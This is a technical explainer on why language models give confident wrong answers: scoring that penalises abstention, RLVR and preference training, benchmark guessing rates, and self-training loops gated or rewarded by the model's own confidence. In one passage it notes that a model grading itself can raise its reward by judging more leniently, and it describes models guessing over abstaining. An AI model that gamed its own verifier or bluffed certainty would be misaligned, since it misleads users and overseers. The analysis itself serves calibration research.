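$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the text. Facts seen once matter because their number is a good estimate of how many facts the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples are one-off birthdays and there are 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so the model should get at least 18% wrong, less $\delta$.

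When a model that has learned the text well doesn't know a birthday, it would spread its probability over many dates. Each date has a low token probability, but sampling still picks one and produces a complete sentence that reads just like a true statement. So from the start, a model's wording can sound sure even when its internal confidence is low.

Later training can remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know". This moves the model's probabilities away from those of the text, which increases $\delta$ and weakens the bound. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same research, stresses that such errors are not inevitable because a model can abstain. However, much of later training gives the model no incentive to abstain.

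### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{answer}] = p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{abstain}] = 0.$$

Answering is better than abstaining whenever $p$, the chance of being right, is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts. A penalty for wrong answers would change this calculation.

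Kalai and colleagues proved that the result holds whatever the model believes about the answer. Every question in their set-up has at least one response that earns the point, and abstaining never does. The probabilities that each response is right must therefore add up to at least 1. Since the number of possible responses is finite, at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

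Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often uses this scoring. A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a model gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, while the abstention gets −0.58, the same as each wrong answer. When all eight answers score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes from questions the model sometimes gets right, though the habit of guessing may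 carry over to questions it can't answer at all.

Evaluations also encourage confident answers because developers choose data, algorithms and models partly by evaluation scores. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations used by prominent leaderboards and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

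The researchers also tested how accuracy changes when a model becomes more cautious. They used a simple confidence gate based on sample agreement. Four models each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether their own two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood; otherwise the model abstained. The table gives the share of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The incorrect shares are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

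| Model | Right, no gate | Wrong, no gate | Right, with gate | Wrong, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The gate removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who chose on accuracy alone would reject the gate for every model.

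### How a reward for correctness concentrates probability

The guessing incentive explains why a model answers, but not why it becomes confident in the answer. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, blamed later training for "destroying calibration" by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error, according to a published summary. The expected values above don't show this, because a model could always guess and still give each guess a probability that matched its accuracy.

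Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, supply a further argument about the probabilities themselves. They consider one question $x$ and all the complete responses $y$ that a model could write to it, including the reasoning. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a response, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(y) = \sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi(y \mid x).$$

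Only the total probability of the right responses affects $J$. Any probability left on wrong responses lowers $J$, even if that probability reflects real doubt. A model can reach the maximum $J$ of 1 by putting all its probability on a single right response.

Ma and colleagues prove that putting all the probability on one response is an optimal solution when training doesn't also reward the model for keeping its probabilities spread out. They conclude that every optimal solution has this form, which is too strong, because splitting the probability equally between two right responses also earns a reward of 1.

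Whether training concentrates probability on the more common right responses depends on the algorithm. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable score, gradient ascent changes the score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(R(y) - J)$. Take two right responses with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and a wrong one with 0.3, so that $J = 0.7$. The changes are proportional to 0.15, 0.06 and −0.21. The wrong response's score falls, but the more common right response's score also rises faster than the rarer one's, and the gap between them keeps growing until the wrong response has disappeared. Other algorithms need not favour the more common response.

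A model that is certain and always right is perfectly calibrated, so none of this is overconfidence until the model meets new questions. Ma and colleagues point out that a model's output probabilities change smoothly with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training question will also be nearly certain on sufficiently similar questions. The right answer can change abruptly, as when someone alters one number in a mathematics problem, and the model stays nearly certain whether or not its answer is still right. The argument doesn't establish how similar the questions must be, so it shows how overconfidence can arise but not how common it will be.

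A reward for correctness can also produce overconfidence on familiar questions if the model cannot tell them apart. Suppose a model is classifying messages as safe or unsafe, and 80% of the messages in a group that all look alike to it are unsafe. If it answers "unsafe" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model does best by always answering "unsafe", and its token probability then reads 100% for an answer that is right 80% of the time.

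Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with eight answers to each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) over only those groups of answers whose confidence exceeded their accuracy. They call the confidence score only "predicted confidence", which could mean stated confidence or token probability, and the concentration argument applies directly only to token probability.

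### Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR compared

Supervised fine-tuning treats the same 80% group of messages differently. It minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The average loss over the group is

$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.8$. Here the best probability for the model to give is the true frequency, so calibration should improve as a by-product.

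In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice commonsense questions and to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. For each task, they trained every model on 500 examples, once with each method. They measured confidence as the token probability of the final choice.

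They then tested the models on new examples from the training datasets (CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation) and, for each task, on a second dataset that the models had not trained on (OpenBookQA and XSTest). Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then ECE, both in per cent and averaged over the three model sizes.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
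| CommonsenseQA | 75.0, 22.6 | 76.3, 7.4 | 79.8, 18.7 |
| OpenBookQA (not trained on) | 86.3, 12.3 | 86.9, 4.6 | 91.1, 7.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4, 19.3 | 86.5, 4.2 | 88.5, 11.3 |
| XSTest (not trained on) | 79.8, 18.9 | 83.0, 9.0 | 84.6, 15.3 |

RLVR had higher accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, by about 3 points on average, but supervised fine-tuning had lower ECE in all 12. Supervised fine-tuning kept its calibration advantage on the new datasets, though the advantage was smaller. Its ECE was about twice as high on XSTest as on OpenAI Moderation. This is a fairly mild test of distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on), because the new datasets contain the same kinds of question as the old ones.

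In this study, ECE fell in every case after RLVR, but mostly because the models made fewer errors, not because their confidence became more informative. After RLVR, the smallest model had an accuracy of 87.8% on OpenAI Moderation and an ECE of 12.2%. These add up to 100%, as they do when a model gives practically every answer a probability of 1 and its ECE therefore equals its error rate. A gate with any ordinary threshold would release all of those answers.

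The models were already this sure before fine-tuning. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the original models and found that in 94.6% to 99.9% of them, the model gave its final choice a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. They suggest that the final token only copies a decision the model already reached in its reasoning. Once the reasoning has settled on option B, the letter B is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated answers to reinforce. Even if there had been some, a reward that depends only on correctness would have scored them the same as overconfident answers that were equally right.

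The supervised models learned to give the label directly, while the RLVR models reasoned first. This difference weakens the comparison as evidence against RLVR, because some of the calibration gap may come from reading token probability after a chain of reasoning. Ma and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that RLVR itself increases overconfidence, because it followed one model through training, but it covers only 30 problems.

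### How preference training rewards assured wording

The correctness rewards described so far ignore tone, so "It's 12 March" and "I'm not sure, but it may be 12 March" get the same reward if the checker accepts both. Preference training affects the wording directly. If raters tend to choose the more assured of two equally accurate answers, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score assured answers higher, and the language model will learn to sound assured.

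Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Reward models commonly assume that raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. If raters choose the assured version 60% of the time, the difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. When training includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the assured version by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is a factor of about 58, so a model that used each version half the time would end up using the assured one about 98% of the time. The raters' mild preference has become the model's nearly fixed habit.

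In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether current reward models have such a preference. They used five reward models, one of which led a public leaderboard, to score answers to questions from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is ...") and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

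All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model that optimised these rewards would therefore score higher by dropping its hedges even when it was wrong, and could sometimes score higher with a confident wrong answer than with a hedged right one.

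Fein and colleagues credit Leng and colleagues with reporting this bias in 2025, and their own tests show that it persists in newer reward models. Developers have had more success with another known bias, the preference for long answers. Several of the newer reward models no longer show it, and some overcorrect, scoring short wrong answers above long right ones.

The preference for assurance was also fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged from direct answers and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer direct wording on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged wording where they could not. They therefore already had the information needed to reward hedging appropriately, but their general preference for assurance had outweighed it. These tests scored prepared answers,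 so they show which wording the reward favours but not how much training on it would change a language model's wording.

### How often current models guess

The tendency to guess varies enormously among current models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures it with a benchmark of factual recall in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

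$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rates below for OpenAI's models, and the benchmark's own page gives the others. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

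| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The guessing rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so it doesn't measure how much the model knows or how often its answers are wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is also the highest, at 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right, which implies a guessing rate of roughly 57%.

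Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that grading without a penalty for errors encourages both models and the companies training them to attempt every question. The firm's main index now includes this benchmark, which does penalise errors, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Guessing rates alone do not show how each company trains its models, because the differences between companies could come from correctness rewards, preference data, instructions, effort settings or the questions each model happens not to know. The rates also don't measure how sure the wrong answers sounded, so a gate's operator would still need to check whether the model's confidence falls when it guesses.

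## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on the answers it is most sure of?

In small experiments, fine-tuning a model on its own answers has tended to make it more confident in its wrong answers, and using only its most confident answers doesn't reliably prevent this. When a gate selects the training examples, the process can run in a loop, where the fine-tuned model answers the questions again and the gate selects from the new answers, without anyone checking whether they are correct.

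Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. The gate keeps the 500 most confident answers, of which 400 are right. This improves the training data, because 80% of the kept answers are right, compared with 60% of all the answers. But the other 100 are errors, and supervised fine-tuning treats them the same as the right answers. The model becomes more likely to repeat these errors, so in the next round they will probably score higher and pass the gate again. The model also isn't trained on the 200 right answers that the gate rejected.

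Machine-learning researchers call this confirmation bias, and they knew of it before large language models. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied image classifiers that label new images themselves and then train on those labels. A naive version overfitted to the wrong labels. Blending training examples together and including a minimum number of properly labelled images in every training batch reduced the problem. The properly labelled images bring in outside information, which the loop above doesn't have.

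### Choosing among questions or among answers

When a model gives one answer per question, the gate can select only which questions to train on. When the model gives several, the gate can also select among the answers to the same question, which can raise accuracy.

Training a model to always give its most common answer can make it more accurate while making its errors look certain. In a hypothetical example with two questions, the model answers the first correctly in 40% of samples and gives three different wrong answers in 20% each. It answers the second correctly in 30% of samples and gives one particular wrong answer in 45%. After training, it always gets the first question right and the second one wrong. Its average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, but sample agreement is now 100% on both questions.

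In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on its own reasoned answers, selected for high agreement among samples. The model had 540 billion parameters, far more than those in the other experiments described here. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4 to 5 percentage points on three other sets. These gains are the best evidence that the loop can work, but they don't show how the model's confidence in its remaining errors changed.

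*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) cites several methods that use confidence scores to guide training. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) instead prompt a model to check its own solutions in mathematics, science and coding, then train it on those that pass.

### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues measured what such a loop does to confidence. Their standard version has no gate, so it shows the effect of self-training alone. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions once each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all the answers for two epochs. They repeated this for five rounds, starting each round from the previous round's model, and ran the whole experiment three times.

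They tested the models on 600 separate multiple-choice questions, using the token probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. The original model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%. Anything that lowered its confidence would therefore have improved its expected calibration error (ECE), and there was little room for the confidence to rise. To get a fairer starting point, the researchers first recalibrated the model by temperature scaling. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option $i$, its recalibrated probability is

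$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where a temperature $T$ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. They fitted $T$ on the original model, at about 10.5, and applied the same value to the final one. The final model's average confidence minus its accuracy is then its drift.

After five rounds, the drift was +0.049, so average confidence was about 5 percentage points too high. Accuracy and AUROC had hardly changed (57.3% to 56.7% and 0.711 to 0.704, respectively). But on the 120 questions where the model was most confident, a fifth of the total, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, and the number of errors rose from 16 to an average of 24. This barely affects AUROC, which gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong answer. But it does affect a gate with a high threshold, which releases only the most confident answers, where accuracy fell.

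The loop therefore shifted overall confidence, which a new temperature can largely correct, and made the ranking of the most confident answers less accurate, which a new temperature generally can't repair. How much the shift matters depends on the gate. With a fixed threshold of 80%, an answer whose score drifts from 77% to 82% now passes, so more answers enter the training data each round. A gate that always keeps the top half is almost unaffected by such a shift, but it still works less well if errors move up the ranking.

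### Why self-training need not raise confidence

It might seem obvious that a model becomes surer of its answers when it trains on them. Sumit and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$. Fine-tuning on $y$ moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, the gradient that raises the answer's probability. If the answers are exact samples from the model, the average direction is

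$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters.

A model with two possible answers shows why the pushes cancel. Suppose it gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Training on A raises A's raw score relative to B's by an amount proportional to 0.2, since A was already likely, while training on B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.8. Over answers sampled from the model, the many small pushes towards A balance the few large ones towards B, so the average change is $0.8\times0.2 - 0.2\times0.8 = 0$.

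A confidence gate upsets this balance. If the gate passes A and rejects B, only the pushes towards A remain, and the average change becomes $0.8\times0.2 = 0.16$. The standard loop had no gate, but it differed from the ideal case in two other ways.

Training used every answer twice. The proof applies only to answers sampled from the current model, but by the second pass the model has already moved towards the stored answers. Training on them again moves it further towards one particular answer to each question instead of its full range of answers.

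The loop also used top-p sampling, a common form of truncated sampling. At each step, the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 0.96, the sampler always chooses it, so the model never trains on the alternatives that would have balanced it. This makes the model surer, which leads the sampler to discard more alternatives in later rounds. The sampler had only one token to choose from at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds.

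The researchers tested both explanations by changing the loop. They tracked entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is zero when a model is certain and grows as its probability spreads out. They averaged it over the tokens of the answers the model generated for training.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Drift in test confidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% | +0.049 | 3 |
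| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | +0.026 | 1 |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% | −0.017 | 3 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | −0.073 | 1 |
| Standard, random half of the answers | 88.1% | −0.003 | 3 |
| Standard, most confident half | 83.0% | +0.046 | 1 |

Using a single pass had the larger effect, and combining it with exact sampling kept entropy flat, as predicted. Training less doesn't fully explain the improvement, because two passes over a random half of the answers take as many training steps as one pass over all of them but reduce entropy by about twice as much per round.

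An average change of zero doesn't guarantee constant entropy, because individual updates still vary. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) gives a theorem that such updates lower entropy in expectation. If a probability of 0.8 is equally likely to move to 0.7 or 0.9, its average is unchanged, but the average entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.47. The flat result above comes from a single run, so it can't rule out a slow decline.

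Although its entropy on the training answers stayed steady, the version with one pass and exact sampling became underconfident on the multiple-choice test questions, with a drift of −0.073. The proof concerns what a model does on average with its own samples, and the test used different questions in a different format.

### Keeping only the confident half

The last row of the table shows the version with a confidence gate. It is fairest to compare this with training on a random half, which uses the same number of examples and training steps. Drift was +0.046 with the confident half and −0.003 with the random half. Entropy also fell faster with the confident half.

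Sumit and colleagues call this single run a warning rather than a result. The random half's drift had a standard deviation of 0.021 across its three runs, so the gap of 0.049 is large but could still be due to chance. The gap is in the direction the two-answer example predicts, because selecting by confidence removes the answers that would have pushed the other way.

The gate used half as many answers as the full loop, which trained on all of them. Its drift was slightly smaller than the full loop's +0.049, but its raw ECE rose slightly more (0.020 against 0.015). Its AUROC was 0.725, close to the random half's 0.721. The run suggests that selecting by confidence raised overall confidence without improving accuracy or ranking much.

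### Preventing collapse and preventing overconfidence

A theoretical result seems to point the other way. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied model collapse, the progressive decline in performance that can occur when models train on earlier models' output. They proved that errors grow exponentially over repeated rounds unless training includes enough real data, but that a model can avoid this even without real data by filtering its outputs according to its internal confidence.

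The two findings are compatible because a model can become overconfident without collapsing. Its accuracy might stay at 60% for ten rounds while its average confidence rises from 60% to 95%. If accuracy and confidence both fall from 60% to 30%, the model has got much worse but may still be well calibrated. A proof that performance stays stable therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays well calibrated.

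The filters also differ. According to Sumit and colleagues, the method in the proof uses the original model, which stays fixed, to score several candidate answers per question, whereas their own gate had only one. A fixed scorer can't become more lenient as training proceeds, but it will keep approving any error it preferred at the start.

Confidence filtering doesn't always prevent collapse. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, had four programming models write code and train on it for five rounds. One gate kept the quarter of the samples with the lowest perplexity, meaning the highest token probabilities. Another kept only code that compiled, a check that doesn't depend on the model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two tests, HumanEval+ and then MBPP+.

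| Model | Start | No gate | Most confident quarter | Code that compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1, 29.4 | 7.3, 1.9 | 6.1, 3.2 | 7.9, 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2, 58.2 | 4.3, 8.2 | 8.5, 10.1 | 9.8, 12.7 |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4, 49.2 | 10.4, 17.2 | 8.5, 11.4 | 8.5, 7.4 |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7, 38.8 | 13.4, 21.4 | 13.4, 17.5 | 17.1, 9.0 |

Every model got much worse under every gate. Compared with no gate, keeping the most confident quarter of answers gave a better final score in three of the eight cases, a worse score in four and the same score in one. These models got worse by far more than Qwen3-1.7B did in Sumit and colleagues' loop, perhaps because they trained for 3,000 steps per round instead of about 375, though the tasks and models also differ.

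Song and colleagues offer an explanation of how a self-run gate can stop working. If the model writes code $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and the gate accepts it with probability $r(c)$, the training data follow the distribution

$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')}.$$

If the gate comes to accept everything the model writes with the same probability $\kappa$, then $q(c) = \kappa\,p(c)/\kappa = p(c)$, and training proceeds as if there were no gate. This limit doesn't quite describe the experiments, in which the self-run gates always kept the top quarter and so continued to select, though possibly for something other than quality.

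A third gate kept the code that the model rated most highly. After five rounds with Qwen2.5-Coder, only 32.0% of the code this gate selected passed a basic execution check, compared with 33.4% in the loop without a gate and 89.8% with the compile gate. Yet self-rating produced the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The ratings must have carried some useful information, but not enough to stop the decline.

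### Recalibrating in each round

If most of the harm is a shift in overall confidence, an operator can correct it by choosing a new temperature after each round. This usually requires graded answers, but Sumit and colleagues also tried a method that needs none. They chose the temperature at which the new model's average entropy on the test questions equalled that of the calibrated original. For all but one version of the loop, the resulting ECE was within 0.01 of the ECE from fitting the temperature to graded answers. The method also worked in a few runs with an 8-billion-parameter model. In one of these runs, where the model was fine-tuned only on reference answers, the method cut ECE from 0.247 to 0.057.

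This method restores the original level of confidence, which is the right level only if accuracy hasn't changed. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points in all the 1.7-billion-parameter runs. If it had fallen from 57% to 30%, as it could in a collapsing loop, matching the old entropy would have left the model badly overconfident. Checking whether accuracy has held still requires some graded answers.

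Calibration can become much worse when the training target is a different signal. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trained a model's stated confidence to match other signals from the same model, also without graded answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.050 when the target was the model's own probability that its answer was true, normalised against alternative answers. When the target was agreement among ten samples, the ECE was 0.432, worse than before training. Sample agreement used directly as the confidence score had an ECE of only 0.093, so training on it amplified its errors.

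The timing of calibration also matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared calibrating before, during and after repeated self-improvement, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models criticised and revised their own answers over several rounds, with their parameters unchanged. They grew more overconfident over the rounds, and their most confident answers became less accurate. The paper's abstract recommends calibrating in every round, but its results and conclusion favour calibrating once at the end. Calibrating at the start or in every round left expected calibration error (ECE) relatively high, and for the Llama 2 model it was higher than with no calibration. The researchers suggest that each revision shifts the model's confidence again.

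The safest reading is that the model has to be recalibrated after the last change to it or its answers. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the new temperatures affected only how they measured confidence, not which answers the model trained on, so earlier recalibrations had no effect on the final model. In a loop with a fixed threshold, earlier recalibrations would affect the final model, because the temperature helps determine which answers pass. The operator would then need to recalibrate before each selection and again before using the final model.

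Changing the temperature won't improve the ranking much, but changing the training loss might. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss for each token, $-\log p$, by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. This gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, which is roughly the opposite of what a confidence gate does. After five rounds with this loss, AUROC was 0.742 instead of 0.704, and accuracy among the most confident fifth was 90.8% instead of 80.0%. The model became underconfident, with a drift of −0.132, but the entropy-matching method cut its ECE from 0.147 to 0.094 and kept the better ranking. The advantage may come partly from the model effectively training less, and three runs were too few to rule this out.

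Mixing in correct answers, the standard defence against collapse, had a similar effect on overall confidence. When the researchers replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, the drift was −0.190, the largest among the versions they ran three times. AUROC didn't clearly improve, though accuracy among the most confident fifth was 88.1%.

### Giving the selection to a separate verifier

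Another approach is to choose the training data with a separate verifier instead of the model's own confidence. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a 0.5-billion-parameter model attempt 200 mathematics problems with known answers. They marked each attempt right or wrong, then trained the verifier, a second copy of the same base model, to predict the mark from the problem, the reasoning and the answer.

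The first model then attempted 100,000 problems without known answers. The verifier labeled 34,731 of these attempts correct, and the researchers kept the 2,911 for which the verifier's output had the lowest entropy. They fine-tuned the first model on these attempts and the original 200 problems.

| Training examples | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 problems with known answers | 26.6% |
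| 200, plus all 100,000 of the model's attempts | 25.6% |
| 200, plus the 34,731 attempts judged correct | 27.4% |
| 200, plus the 2,911 surest of those | 30.1% |
| 3,000 problems with known answers | 30.6% |

The verifier's verdict alone was a weak filter. If the model solved about 25% of the 100,000 problems, as it did in the test, then at most about 25,000 attempts were right, and more than a quarter of those judged correct must have been wrong. Adding a threshold on the verifier's confidence helped more than having twelve times as many examples. This is still a confidence gate, but it uses the confidence of a verifier trained on real marks, and fine-tuning the first model doesn't change the verifier.

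In reinforcement learning, a model's own verdicts can serve as the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a model sharing its parameters with its verifier can raise its score either by writing better answers or by judging them more leniently. With a separate verifier, only changes to the answers can raise the score.

The evidence for a gain is modest. The model solved about 18 more of the 500 test problems than it did when trained on the 200 problems alone. In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote programs to answer questions about images, and its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 54.1%. The mathematics experiment used another 500 problems with known answers to decide when to stop training and how strict to make the threshold, so it needed more than 200 labels.

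In both experiments, the verifier started from the same base model as the answering model, so they may share misconceptions. Kato and colleagues also ran only one round and didn't measure the answering model's calibration. Over several rounds, a fixed verifier would be grading answers increasingly unlike those it was trained on. Sumit and colleagues cite work by Yi and colleagues (2025) showing that even with an external verifier, early gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. Grading a fresh sample of the accepted answers in each round would show when this was happening, and the grades could also be used to retrain the verifier.

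## What happens when confidence itself is the reward?

When confidence is the reward, a model often becomes more accurate at first, but with longer training its confidence tends to rise while its accuracy falls. This training pushes confidence up more strongly than fine-tuning on selected answers does, because every increase in confidence raises the reward, whereas a selected answer only has to pass the gate.

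### How Intuitor turns certainty into a reward

Reinforcement learning without outside labels replaces the correctness check with a score computed from the model's own output. In Intuitor, the method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, this score is self-certainty, a form of internal confidence based on token probabilities. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$,

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_i(j)\bigr),$$

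where $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $|V|$ the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, $p_i(j)$ the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, and $U$ the distribution that gives every token the same probability. The score is zero when the model finds all tokens equally likely. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43 at that position, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The average covers the whole answer, including the reasoning, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

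In one update, the model writes seven answers to each of 128 mathematics problems. Intuitor replaces the correctness reward in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with each answer's self-certainty, and uses a small KL penalty. An answer with above-average self-certainty for its problem gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. For example, if four answers have self-certainties of 20, 22, 24 and 26, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the last answer is reinforced most even if it is the only wrong one.

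A correctness reward provides no training signal on questions the model gets wrong every time, because all its answers score the same. Self-certainty scores almost always differ between answers, so the model also trains on those questions and learns to prefer the wrong answer it is most confident in.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (MATH500 and GSM8K) and two programming tests.

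| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor achieved most of the correctness reward's gain in mathematics without seeing a correct answer, and did better than the correctness reward on programming, which neither method used in training. On models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, it matched or slightly beat the correctness reward on MATH500. A random reward made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse, so the gains did not come from training the model on its own answers alone.

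Some of the improvement came from learning to respond in the expected form. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After 58 updates with Intuitor, it scored 71.1%. That few updates, with no correct answers to learn from, could hardly have taught it the mathematics, so it must already have had most of the ability.

### Why some certainty rewards are easier to exploit

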